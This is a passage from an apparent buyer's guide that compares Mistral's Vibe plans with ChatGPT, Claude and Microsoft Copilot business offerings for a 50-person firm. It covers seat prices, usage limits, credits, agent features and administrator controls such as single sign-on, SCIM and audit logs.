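Mistral's billing documentation has no separate rule for Enterprise customers who exceed their allowance. Their extra requests may fail without prepaid credits, as on the self-serve plans, or their contract could let them keep working and pay afterwards. The firm should have the contract specify which applies and what extra tokens cost.

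### What Enterprise costs

According to Mistral, invoices can include a charge for each Enterprise seat, so at least part of the negotiated price probably depends on the number of users.

In May 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions put the typical price of Enterprise at more than $20,000 a month but gave no source, so the figure is weak evidence. It is also a poor guide for a small firm, because a company with 50 employees would pay at least $400 per person a month, 16 times the price of Team. If the estimate reflects real contracts, they are probably for much larger customers or include custom models and private servers.

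A firm of 50 that needs only SSO and audit logs should ask Mistral for a quote that excludes custom work and compare it with the $14,994 a year that Team would cost with monthly billing. The difference is the price of the two controls and any extra support and usage in the contract.

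## Vibe compared with ChatGPT Business and Enterprise

A 50-person company that needs single sign-on has to negotiate an Enterprise contract with Mistral. OpenAI includes single sign-on in ChatGPT Business, its self-serve plan for companies. With annual billing, 50 Standard seats in ChatGPT Business cost $12,000 a year, compared with $11,994 for 50 Vibe Team seats.

ChatGPT Business also has Premium seats, which give access to the same products as Standard seats but have higher usage limits. A firm can mix the two, and in early December 2026 it could start with one paid seat, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. About a month earlier, OpenAI's general FAQ, *ChatGPT Business*, still listed a minimum of two. Since 24 August, OpenAI has limited new subscriptions to 200 seats. Larger companies need ChatGPT Enterprise, which has no published price.

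The table gives prices in US dollars before tax. The ChatGPT prices date from early December 2026 and Vibe's from October.

| | Vibe Team | ChatGPT Business, Standard | ChatGPT Business, Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat, monthly billing | $24.99 | $25 | $125 |
| Seat, annual billing | $19.99 a month | $20 a month | $100 a month |
| 50 seats for a year, annual billing | $11,994 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
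| Office agent | Work mode | ChatGPT Work | ChatGPT Work |
| Coding agent | Code mode | Codex | Codex |
| Single sign-on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data export | Yes | No self-service export | No self-service export |
| Credits extend | Coding and API use | Work, Codex and advanced chat features | Work, Codex and advanced chat features |

OpenAI's prices can vary by country and currency. In countries with VAT, a business that enters its tax ID at checkout pays no VAT on the purchase.

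### How the prices came to match

Until 2 April 2026, the firm would have paid OpenAI $15,000 a year, because ChatGPT Business cost $25 a seat a month even with annual billing. OpenAI then cut that price to $20, as it announced in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). Mistral launched Vibe eight weeks later at one cent less per seat.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Mistral sells Le Chat Team, including its coding tool, at $24.99 a seat |
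| 2 April | OpenAI cuts the annual Business price and introduces Codex-only seats |
| 28 May | Mistral renames Le Chat as Vibe and keeps its prices |
| 24 June | OpenAI withdraws Codex-only seats from new Business customers |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work |
| 25 August | OpenAI adds Premium seats |
| 30 October | OpenAI announces that it is doubling Premium's usage limits |
| December | OpenAI is due to combine the ChatGPT and Codex allowances |

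Mistral carried over Le Chat's older prices to Vibe, so it did not set them in response to OpenAI's cut. The cut brought OpenAI's price down to roughly what Mistral was charging, but OpenAI did not mention Mistral and presented the cut as a way to make ChatGPT more accessible to teams.

OpenAI charged for Codex-only seats by the token, with no fixed fee. They would have suited a firm with a few occasional programmers. A new Business customer now has to give each of those programmers at least a Standard seat.

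### ChatGPT Work and Codex

ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's agent for office tasks, and Codex is its agent for programming. The sales manager's Monday report from the earlier example would run in Work much as it does in Vibe, with the manager approving important actions. Work can deliver the report as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, scheduled tasks can repeat at set times, start on a trigger or watch for changes.

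OpenAI's agents also have more access to the user's computer. In the desktop app, Work can use local files and programs with the user's permission, and Codex can see, click and type in Windows applications. This helps an accountant whose old bookkeeping program has no connector, because with Vibe somebody would have to build one.

European firms may not be able to use all of these desktop features. OpenAI's Record & Replay, which turns a demonstrated task into a reusable skill, was not available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland when it launched in June.

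Like Vibe's coding agent, Codex changes and tests code. Its desktop app can handle several repositories in one project. A programmer can also use a phone to start a job on a connected office computer, check its progress and approve Codex's actions.

The number of connectors is a poor basis for choosing between the two products. Mistral advertises more than 100, while OpenAI offers its connections through plugins, which can bundle several apps with instructions for a particular job. In June alone, OpenAI added 66 plugins for single apps, including Salesforce and Databricks. A firm would learn more by listing the five or six programs it depends on and testing what each assistant can do in them. Until June, for example, ChatGPT could only search in Slack. OpenAI then added actions such as uploading files and creating reminders.

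### Usage limits and credits

ChatGPT Business is probably more generous for short questions. Its fast setting, Instant, is virtually unlimited, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Vibe Team may be limited to about 150 messages a day, if TechRadar's estimate of the free allowance is right. But ChatGPT sometimes adds reasoning to an Instant request automatically, which can use up a separate, limited allowance. Users can adjust this in the settings.

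The limits on agents are harder to compare. A Standard seat has both a weekly limit and a five-hour limit on Work and Codex. OpenAI estimates that the five-hour limit allows 15 to 150 messages with GPT-6.1 Sol, or 5 to 45 with the more demanding GPT-6 Astra. These figures are for tasks on the user's own computer, and cloud tasks can use more of the allowance. OpenAI at least publishes estimates, but the ranges are so wide that a programmer can't tell whether the allowance will last the full five hours.

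Premium seats have no five-hour limit. OpenAI launched them with five times the usage of Standard seats, as it explained in *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026). McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced it was doubling the Premium limits. If the Standard allowance stayed the same, Premium seats should have ten times the Standard usage, but OpenAI's FAQ still listed five times in early November.

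If the firm gave Premium seats to its ten programmers and Standard seats to the other 40 employees, it would pay $21,600 a year with annual billing. It could instead give everyone a Standard seat and buy a shared pool of credits for the heavy users. Employees who exceed their seat's limit on a feature draw on the pool. If the pool is empty, they can't use that feature until their allowance resets or the firm buys more credits. Account owners can turn on automatic recharge and set monthly limits on credit use, and credits normally expire after 12 months, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*.

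In an August promotion, OpenAI valued 2,500 credits at $100, or four cents each. With annual billing, a Premium seat costs $80 a month more than a Standard seat, which would buy 2,000 credits at that rate. A programmer who regularly needs more than 2,000 credits a month should probably have a Premium seat. The firm could start with credits and upgrade people once it knows their usage, since OpenAI charges only the price difference for the rest of the billing period. Owners can also move a Premium seat between employees at no charge.

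Credits give ChatGPT an advantage for office staff. They cover deep research, image generation and reasoning models as well as coding, so an accountant who reaches a limit can continue, whereas one on Vibe Team may have to wait. But the cost can add up. In July OpenAI priced voice conversations in Chat at five credits a minute after the first hour, or $12 an hour at the August rate.

ChatGPT Business does not include API use, which OpenAI bills separately. A firm's own software therefore cannot use up its programmers' coding allowance, although it can with Mistral.

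### The shared allowance planned for December

OpenAI says in *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* that from December 2026, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. Instant chat will not count towards it. For now, Work and Codex share an allowance but ordinary chat has its own, so a programmer who has used up Codex for the week can still discuss a difficult bug with a reasoning model in chat.

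OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the new allowance. Keverenge's *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects most users to hit their limits less often than they do today. OpenAI itself says only that it expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. People who use both chat and Codex heavily could lose the most. Someone who uses only one of them could gain if the new allowance is larger than either of the old ones.

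The change had probably not reached Business customers by early December, because OpenAI's documentation for them still listed separate chat allowances. OpenAI is also doubling the weekly Work and Codex allowance until 31 December for Business accounts created between 23 November and 7 December, so a firm that finds the limits sufficient in a December trial may find them tight in January.

### Administrator controls

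ChatGPT Business includes domain verification and single sign-on, according to OpenAI's *Setting up single sign-on (SSO) for ChatGPT Business*. It supports SAML, a login standard that Mistral offers only to Enterprise customers, and OpenID Connect, which Mistral does not support. A firm that requires SSO would therefore choose between ChatGPT Business at $12,000 a year and Mistral's Enterprise plan at whatever price Mistral quotes.

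Neither ChatGPT Business nor Vibe Team includes SCIM, which copies users and groups from the company's directory, so an administrator has to remove departing employees by hand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* does not mention audit logs, so a firm that needs them should ask before buying.

Vibe Team includes data export, which is an advantage if a firm wants to leave the service. Employees on ChatGPT Business cannot export their data themselves.

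Firms also need to watch the number of seats more closely with ChatGPT Business than with Vibe. Employees can invite colleagues whenever a paid seat is free, and administrators can't prevent this. OpenAI advises owners who see an unexpected charge to check whether its auto-join feature has added a paid seat. Mistral's automatic assignment uses only seats the firm has already bought. Removing someone from ChatGPT Business doesn't reduce the bill unless an owner also schedules fewer seats for the next billing period.

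### When a firm needs ChatGPT Enterprise

Most firms with 50 people could stay on ChatGPT Business. They would need Enterprise if they want SCIM or want OpenAI to retain none of their data. Their accounts department might also insist on Enterprise, because Business customers must pay by card for anything a gift-card balance does not cover, and cannot use purchase orders or bank transfers.

ChatGPT Enterprise customers either pay for tokens in US dollars at negotiated rates or buy a pool of credits that all employees share. Seats have no individual limits by default, and a few heavy users could use up the pool, so OpenAI lets administrators set monthly limits for everyone, for a group or for one person.

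A separate setting controls what happens when the pool is empty. It defaults to "No limit", so employees can keep working and OpenAI may bill the company for the excess. A company that wants a fixed budget has to change this setting. On the Business plan, usage stops when the credits run out unless the owner has turned on automatic recharge.

### Is Vibe Pro the cheapest paid assistant?

OpenAI already had a cheaper paid plan than Vibe when TechRadar called Vibe "the most affordable premium AI assistant from a major provider" in July 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Go worldwide in January at $8 a month in the United States, according to iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier*. The price was the same in October, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Go vs Plus*.

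| Individual plan | Monthly price in US dollars | With annual billing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Not available |
| Vibe Pro | $14.99 | About $11.99 a month |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Not available |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Not available |

ChatGPT Go is cheaper than Vibe Pro, even with Mistral's annual discount. Mistral's student plan costs only $5.99, but most people cannot buy it.

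TechRadar's claim is easier to defend if "premium" means a plan with full access to agents. OpenAI left Go out when it released Work on the web and mobile, and it says in *What is ChatGPT Go?* that some advanced products require Plus or another plan. It is also testing advertisements on Go in some regions, but has promised not to show them on Plus, Pro and Business. Go is mainly for people who want more image generation, file uploads and data analysis than the free plan allows.

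ChatGPT Plus, which includes Work and Codex, is the closest match to Vibe Pro. ChatGPT Pro, despite its similar name, is for much heavier use. Vibe Pro costs a quarter less than Plus when billed monthly and about 40% less when billed annually, because Plus can't be paid for a year in advance, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* A freelancer who wants an agent for both office work and coding would save about $60 a year with Vibe, or $96 by paying annually. Companies that need a shared account would save almost nothing, because Vibe Team costs only a cent less per seat each month than ChatGPT Business.

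## Vibe compared with Claude Team and Enterprise

Claude Team has the same seat prices as ChatGPT Business. With annual billing, 50 Standard seats cost $12,000 a year, $6 more than 50 Vibe Team seats. With Claude Enterprise, the firm instead pays a seat fee that includes no usage, then pays for every token its employees use.

The table gives prices in US dollars before tax. The Claude Team prices are for US customers in late 2026. The Enterprise seat fee is from August, and Vibe's prices are from October.

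| | Vibe Team | Claude Team, Standard | Claude Team, Premium | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat, monthly billing | $24.99 | $25 | $125 | Not available |
| Seat, annual billing | $19.99 a month | $20 a month | $100 a month | $20 a month |
| 50 seats for a year, annual billing | $11,994 | $12,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 plus all usage |
| Included usage | Up to 6 times Vibe Free's messages | 1.25 times Claude Pro's allowance per session | 6.25 times Claude Pro's allowance per session | None |

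### Seats and limits on Claude Team

Anthropic cut its Team prices to these levels on 28 January 2026 (Anthropic, *Updates to Claude Team*, 2026). OpenAI cut its Standard price to the same level in April.

A Claude Team plan can have 2 to 150 seats, in any mix of Standard and Premium. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, each seat has one usage limit for every five-hour session and another for the week, and employees cannot share their allowances. Like Mistral, Anthropic describes its allowances as multiples of a figure it does not publish.

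Premium users can also use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Standard users have to pay for Fable with usage credits, which Anthropic sells for work beyond a seat's allowance.

Team customers also get free API credits, worth $20 a month for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat. Anthropic pools the credits and caps the pool at $500 a month, so a firm with 50 Standard seats gets $500, not $1,000. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the firm has to claim the credits, and they expire at the end of each billing cycle. The firm can use them for its own software but not for ordinary Claude Code sessions. If the firm with 50 Standard seats used all its credits, it would get $6,000 of API use a year, half the price of its seats.

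### Claude Code and Cowork

Every Claude Team and Enterprise seat includes Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, and Cowork, its agent for other office work. A Vibe seat similarly includes Code mode and Work mode.

Claude Code runs in the terminal, in code editors, on the web and in Anthropic's desktop and mobile apps. Cowork can do a task similar to the sales manager's Monday report. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, Cowork collects a week of marketing figures every Monday, compares them with the week before, flags any that changed by more than 10% and saves the slides in Google Drive.

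In the desktop app, Cowork can also read and edit files in folders the user chooses. If a program has no connector, Claude can try the browser and, as a last resort, control the screen directly, though Anthropic still calls screen control a research preview. Users can have Claude show its plan and wait for approval before doing anything significant, and Claude always needs approval to delete something.

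Anthropic is merging Cowork with ordinary chat, as Mistral has been doing with Work and Chat since September. Claude moves a conversation to a virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud if the task involves running code or working with files. Enterprise customers got the merged version on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). For Team customers, it became the default on 1 December unless an owner had chosen to keep it off, and Anthropic will retire the separate versions on 1 February 2027, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*.

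The merger makes Claude simpler to use but makes costs harder to predict, because employees no longer choose between chat and agent tasks, which use far more tokens. Agent tasks use up an employee's allowance faster on Team and add to the bill on Enterprise.

### How Claude Enterprise charges

A firm can buy Claude Enterprise online with a minimum of 20 seats, or through Anthropic's sales staff with a minimum of 50, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Unlike Mistral and OpenAI, Anthropic publishes prices for its Enterprise plan. Its Japanese pricing page gave the seat fee as $20 a month in August 2026.

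The firm first pays for a year of seats. It can add seats during the year, but if it bought the plan online, it can't remove any until renewal. The seat fee covers access to chat, Claude Code and Cowork, but doesn't include any usage.

Anthropic then charges for each token at its API rates. In August, Claude Sonnet 5, a model for everyday work, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An accountant's question with 5,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer would cost 1.5 cents. Twenty such questions every working day would cost about $6 a month.

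How the firm pays for those tokens depends on how it bought the plan, as Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains. Firms that bought online pay in advance for credits that all their employees share. When the credits run out, everyone loses access until the firm buys more. Firms that bought through Anthropic's sales team get a monthly invoice for what their employees used. Their employees can keep working, but the bill has no limit unless the firm sets one.

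### The end of bundled usage

Claude Enterprise customers used to pay a flat fee of up to $200 per user a month, which included a set amount of discounted tokens, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*. An Anthropic spokesperson said metered pricing began in November 2025, but the change became widely known only in April 2026, when the news site The Information reported it. Customers on older contracts move to the new pricing when they renew. Digital Today reported that the change did not affect Team.

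Reports from that month give different seat fees. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) lists $20 for technical staff and $10 for business users. These prices probably correspond to two seat types, one with Claude Code and one without, that Anthropic has since closed to new customers. New contracts have a single seat type that includes everything.

Tarre also reported that customers had to commit to a monthly amount based on Anthropic's estimate of their usage and pay it even if they used less. Anthropic's current billing documentation mentions only charges for actual use. But the company offers incentives for committed spending to customers who buy through its sales staff, so those customers should check their contract for a minimum.

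Fredrik Filipsson of Redress Compliance estimated that heavy users could pay two or three times as much as before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. NPI Financial, another adviser on software contracts, expected costs to rise for most organisations. Both firms sell help with negotiating such contracts, so they have some interest in alarming customers.

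Anthropic has offered some of its largest customers discounts of more than 30%, but the best terms require proof that a set share of the customer's AI budget goes to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026). A firm of 50 people should probably budget at list prices.

### The same 50 people on Team and Enterprise

Claude Team costs the firm $12,000 a year if everyone can work within a Standard seat's limits, or $21,600 if its ten programmers need Premium seats.

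On Enterprise, the seats also cost $12,000, but the programmers' usage is billed on top of that. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, enterprise customers spend an average of about $13 per developer per day of use, or $150 to $250 per developer a month. Ten average developers would add $18,000 to $30,000 a year. If the other 40 employees each ask 20 questions a day, as the accountant does, they would add about $3,000 a year.

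| Plan for 50 people | Assumed use | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe Team | Within the included usage | $11,994 |
| Claude Team, all Standard | Within the limits | $12,000 |
| Claude Team, 10 Premium and 40 Standard | Within the limits | $21,600 |
| Claude Enterprise | Ten average developers, 40 people who only chat | About $33,000 to $45,000 |
| Claude Enterprise | Ten developers at $30 a day, 40 people who only chat | About $91,000 |

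The last row assumes 21 working days a month. The estimate is high for a whole team, since 90% of Claude Code users spend less than $30 a day, but one or two programmers could easily spend that much.

At the old prices Tarre reported ($200 for a Premium seat and $40 for a Standard seat), the same firm would have paid $43,200 a year. Metered billing would therefore cost it about the same or less if its programmers' usage is average and its office staff only chat. The advisers' warnings apply more to firms that use agents heavily.

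Office staff can be heavy users too. A task that uses as many tokens as the coding session priced earlier for Mistral would cost about $2.30 with Sonnet 5 at its August price, ignoring the surcharge for storing text in the cache. If each of the 40 office workers gave Claude one such task every working day, they would add about $23,000 a year, roughly as much as the programmers.

The average has also risen. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put it at $6 per developer per day in mid-2025, less than half the current figure. A firm that budgeted for the year ahead on that basis could have used up its budget halfway through.

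### Heavy use on Vibe and Claude

The same coding session costs about 67 cents with Mistral Large 4 and would have cost about $5.75 with Claude Opus 5 at its August price. Anthropic recommends an Opus model as the default for Claude Code. At two sessions per working day, a programmer would use about $28 of tokens a month with Mistral and about $240 with Opus, which is within Anthropic's published range.

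At ten sessions a day, ten programmers would use about $12,000 of tokens a month with Opus and $1,400 with Mistral. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and do equally good work, which is unlikely. A cheaper session may not save any money if a programmer has to repeat or correct it.

On Vibe Team, coding beyond the included usage costs extra only if an administrator has enabled pay-as-you-go, which limits the firm's financial risk. Claude Team works similarly, but its usage credits also cover chat and Cowork.

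On Claude Enterprise, the firm has to set its own spending limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, administrators can set them for the organisation, for each member of a group or for one person. They could allow each programmer $300 a month and each office worker $20, which would cap most usage at $3,800 a month. With the seat fees, the firm would pay at most about $57,600 a year.

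One exception is Claude Tag, which lets employees use Claude in Slack. Its work in Slack channels is billed to the organisation, which has to set a separate limit for it because personal and group limits don't apply.

Limits also interrupt work. If a programmer reaches the $300 limit during a long task, the task may stop unfinished. The programmer can ask for more from within Claude, but then has to wait until an administrator approves the request or the limit resets on the first of the month. Administrators can instead give the programmers a shared monthly budget, so that money one programmer doesn't use is available to the others.

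### Administrator controls

Like ChatGPT Business, Claude Team includes single sign-on, which Mistral offers only in its own Enterprise plan. Claude Team can also create an employee's account automatically at the first login.

| Control | Vibe Team | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single sign-on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation-wide connector controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
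| Role-based access control | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| SCIM | No | No | Yes |
| Audit logs | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's documents conflict on whether Claude Team includes role-based access control. The help page for Team lists it, but Anthropic's plan comparison in November 2026 reserved it for Enterprise. Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise* also lists it among the features that Enterprise adds, so Team customers probably get only a few built-in roles, such as owner. The documents conflict in the same way on domain capture, which adds people who sign up with a company email address to the firm's account. Vibe Team may be the better choice for a firm that wants to give finance staff and programmers different permissions but can do without SSO.

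For a firm that needs audit logs or SCIM, Claude Enterprise has a published price and Mistral's plan does not. Twenty seats cost $4,800 a year plus usage, and the firm can buy them online. But a firm that moves from Claude Team to Enterprise for audit logs loses its included usage. An Enterprise seat costs $20 a month, the same as a Standard Team seat billed annually, so all the token charges are an added expense.

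### Claude Pro and Vibe Pro

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, or $200 a year if paid in advance, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* at the end of November 2026. Vibe Pro costs $14.99 a month, or about $144 a year. A freelancer would save about $60 a year with Vibe on monthly billing, or about $56 on annual billing.

Claude Pro and Vibe Pro both include agents for office work and coding, and let users schedule tasks. Vibe Pro probably also includes $25.50 a month in API credits, while Claude Pro includes none. The credits could matter more than the difference in price to a freelancer who builds software on the API and has a business account with Mistral.

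Claude Pro is more flexible when the included usage runs out. Subscribers can buy usage credits to continue both chatting and coding at API rates. They can also use credits to try Fable without upgrading to Anthropic's $100 Max plan, which includes it. A freelancer who regularly reaches Claude Pro's limits could soon spend more on credits than the $5 a month saved by choosing Vibe.

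## Vibe compared with Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft sells Copilot mostly as an addition to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. A firm of 50 that already has Microsoft 365 may be able to add Copilot for $5,700 a year, less than half the price of Vibe Team. A firm of the same size that uses Google Workspace would have to buy a second office suite to get Copilot. Microsoft's Business Standard plan and Copilot would together cost $14,100 a year. Neither price includes Copilot's agent for longer tasks, which Microsoft charges for by use.

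The table gives list prices in US dollars before tax, per user per month with annual billing. The E3, E5 and Agent 365 prices took effect between May and July 2026, and Microsoft was advertising the others in November and December.

| Product | Price | Base licence |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business (add-on) | $21, or $18 in the first year if bought by 31 December | A Microsoft 365 Business plan |
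| Business Standard with Copilot | $23.50 | None, as it includes the Office apps |
| Business Premium with Copilot | $32 | None, as it includes the Office apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (enterprise add-on) | $30 | An eligible plan such as E3 ($39) or E5 ($60) |
| Agent 365 | $15 | Sold separately or as part of E7 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 | None, as it includes E5, Copilot and Agent 365 |

Copilot Business is for companies with up to 300 seats. It has the same features as the $30 enterprise version, according to the reseller Pax8's *Your SMB AI Opportunity Is Here*. But only customers with a Business plan can buy it, so a 50-person firm that uses E3 has to buy the $30 version.

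E7 also includes the Entra Suite, which controls who can access which systems. E7's four parts would cost $117 bought separately, according to the licensing adviser SAMexpert. For 50 people, E7 costs $59,400 a year, about five times as much as Vibe Team, but much of that pays for office software and security that Vibe doesn't offer.

### The add-on and the bundle

Copilot Business costs $12,600 a year for 50 people at list price, slightly more than Vibe Team at $11,994. Copilot's current discount reduces the first year to $10,800.

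A firm that has Business Standard or Business Premium can probably do better by switching to the version with Copilot. *Act Now* (bryallen, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, gave the July prices of these plans with the Copilot add-on as $35 and $43 a month. Subtracting $21 for the add-on leaves $14 for Business Standard and $22 for Business Premium. Collab365's *Microsoft makes Copilot bundles permanent for small business customers* reports that Microsoft then made bundles at $23.50 and $32 permanent from 1 July. Copilot therefore adds only $9.50 a month to Business Standard and $10 to Business Premium. A firm partway through an annual subscription would need to check whether it can switch before renewal.

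The low bundle prices are for firms that pay a year in advance. In July, Pax8 listed Business Standard with Copilot at $36.10 for a one-year commitment paid monthly. That figure may be out of date, and the same list contains at least one apparent mistake, so a firm that wants to pay monthly should get a quote. Pax8 listed the add-on alone at $25.20 with no annual commitment, which is close to Vibe Team's monthly price.

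### What 50 people would pay

The table shows how much more each firm would spend per year, at list prices with annual billing and before usage charges.

| What the firm has now | Adding Copilot | Adding Vibe Team |
|---|---|---|
| Business Standard, keeps it and buys the add-on | $12,600 | $11,994 |
| Business Standard, switches to the bundle | $5,700 | $11,994 |
| Business Premium, switches to the bundle | $6,000 | $11,994 |
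| E3, buys the enterprise add-on | $18,000 | $11,994 |
| No office suite, buys Business Standard | $14,100 | $20,394 |
| Google Workspace, keeps it | $14,100 | $11,994 |

The firm without an office suite needs email and word processing whichever assistant it chooses. With Vibe, it would pay $8,400 for Business Standard and $11,994 for the assistant. It would save about $6,300 by buying Microsoft's bundle instead.

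The firm with Google Workspace would save about $2,100 a year with Vibe and avoid maintaining two office suites. Until 31 December it could get Copilot for less in a promotional bundle with Business Basic, Microsoft's cheapest business plan, at $21 per user. The bundle would still cost $12,600 for the first year, and employees would do most of their work in Google's programs, where Copilot's main advantage doesn't apply.

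Firms on eligible Microsoft 365 plans already have a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge. It can search the web, read files that an employee uploads and help in Outlook, but Microsoft reserves connectors and most access to company data for paying Copilot customers. Before buying 50 seats of any assistant, a firm could find out which employees need more than Copilot Chat.

Copilot Chat isn't entirely free, however. Microsoft raised the price of E3 from $36 to $39 on 1 July 2026 and named Copilot Chat as one reason for its price increases, according to Novaknown's *Microsoft's AI Chief Promises Abundance as Microsoft 365 Prices Rise* (2026). A firm that keeps Microsoft 365 and chooses Vibe still pays the higher price.

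### Agent tasks cost extra

The closest equivalent to Vibe's Work mode is Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across several programs. It is a separate product from Anthropic's Cowork, though it ran only on Anthropic's models at first. Microsoft's March blog post listed it among the features included in Copilot Business. By the time Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June, Microsoft had decided to charge for its use on top of the licence (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*).

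Microsoft extended this approach in September. The licence covers everyday work such as chatting, summarising a document or drafting in Word. Customers pay for Cowork and the most advanced models with Copilot Credits. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) explains that customers need both the licence and the credits to use these. If a company hasn't enabled credits, its employees will still see the advanced features but won't be able to use them.

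A credit costs one cent. Millward's *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates for typical tasks:

| Task | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A weekly status update from a few sources | Up to $3 |
| Medium | A briefing document, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting | Up to $7 |
| Heavy | An analysis of several months of product data | More than $7 |

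The sales manager's Monday report would probably be a light task and cost up to $156 a year. If all 50 employees ran one such task a week, the firm would pay up to $7,800 a year. Adding the $5,700 bundle would bring Copilot's total to up to $13,500, more than Vibe Team. At $3 a task, Copilot stops being cheaper at about 42 tasks per employee a year. Vibe's price includes Work mode, though heavy users could run into its unpublished limits.

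New customers should also check their spending limit. Microsoft planned to turn on usage billing by default from 1 December for new Copilot Business seats bought through its resellers, according to Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (2026). The default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month, or about $40. For 50 people, usage charges could reach $24,000 a year, four times what the firm pays to add Copilot to Business Standard. Microsoft charges only for what employees use, and the reseller can lower the limit or set it to zero. Administrators can also set budgets for groups and individual users.

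Everyday use has limits too, though Microsoft says most people never reach them. Those who do can let Copilot choose the model and continue at no extra cost, or pay with credits to keep using the model they want.

### Working inside Office

Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel, so an accountant revising a supplier contract doesn't have to move text between programs. In Word, Copilot can summarise the contract, suggest edits and draft a new clause in the open document. It can also summarise a long email thread from the supplier in Outlook, list the actions agreed in a Teams call, and analyse and chart the supplier's prices in Excel.

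Vibe reaches the same information through connectors. It can find the contract in SharePoint, read the emails in Outlook, write a revised draft in Canvas and send the finished work back to SharePoint. But the accountant works in a second window and may have to restore formatting or compare two versions, which can take longer than making a quick edit.

Having an assistant inside Word matters less for work that combines several sources into a new document, such as the Monday report. There is no Word file to edit yet, and the manager mainly wants the agent to find the right figures. Copilot also has connectors for data outside Microsoft 365, so neither product is limited to one company's programs. A firm whose staff work mostly in Slack, Linear and Google Docs would get little from an assistant inside Word.

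TechRadar judged that Copilot and Google's Gemini have a "clear lead" over Vibe in integrating with their own office suites, and advised teams that depend on Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace against buying Vibe. Its reviewer didn't describe a side-by-side test with Copilot, but the judgement is still convincing because Microsoft controls both the assistant and the programs it works in. Mistral has since released its desktop app, but the main addition was for coding.

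Copilot is also less work for the administrator. It uses the firm's existing Microsoft 365 permissions and security settings, and employees sign in with their existing work accounts. With Vibe, the firm has to set up connectors and permissions separately, and single sign-on requires the Enterprise plan.

A trial should therefore include both kinds of work. A firm could have a few people edit real documents and prepare a recurring report with each product, and record how long the corrections take. The editing would test what the Copilot licence includes, and the reports would show how quickly Cowork uses credits.

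### Agent 365

As a company adopts more agents, its administrators need to know which ones exist, what they can reach and what they are doing. Microsoft's product for this is Agent 365, which doesn't do office work itself. Microsoft released it on 1 May 2026 so that companies could manage agents with the tools they already use for employees, according to Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month "E7" tier for Microsoft 365 Enterprise*.

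Besides Entra, those tools include Defender, which looks for attacks, and Purview, which protects and tracks data. If a purchasing department built an agent that reads supplier emails and updates orders, the security team could use Agent 365 to supervise that agent through the same systems it uses for the purchasing staff. According to Microsoft, Agent 365 covered more than 50 million agents by November (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

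Vibe has connector controls for each workspace, and its Enterprise plan has an audit log, but these cover activity in Mistral's products. Microsoft intends Agent 365 to be one place where a company can manage all its agents. A buyer who wants to manage Vibe's agents in Agent 365 should confirm that this works before paying for both.

For 50 people, Agent 365 would cost $9,000 a year, more than adding Copilot to Business Standard. A firm with three or four agents could probably track them in a spreadsheet and use each product's built-in controls. The price is easier to justify at a company where many departments build agents and nobody has a complete list.

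### GitHub Copilot and Vibe's coding agent

Microsoft's main coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, is a separate subscription from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Business plan costs $19 per user a month and the Enterprise plan $39, and each includes credits equal to its price, according to GitHub (2026). Since 1 June 2026, chat and agent sessions have used credits at a rate that depends on the model and the number of tokens, while suggestions that complete a line of code remain free. A company's programmers share their credits, and when these run out, the company can pay for more or stop further use. For ten programmers, the Business plan would cost $2,280 a year. Vibe Team includes Code mode in every seat, so a firm that already has Vibe for its office staff pays nothing extra until its programmers exceed the included usage. GitHub's $19 allowance is fairly small for agent work, since two coding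 sessions per working day, of the size priced earlier, would use about $28 of tokens a month even at Mistral's low rates. GitHub stopped selling new Business subscriptions online in April and announced in August that it would reopen sign-ups with further billing changes, so new customers should check the current terms.

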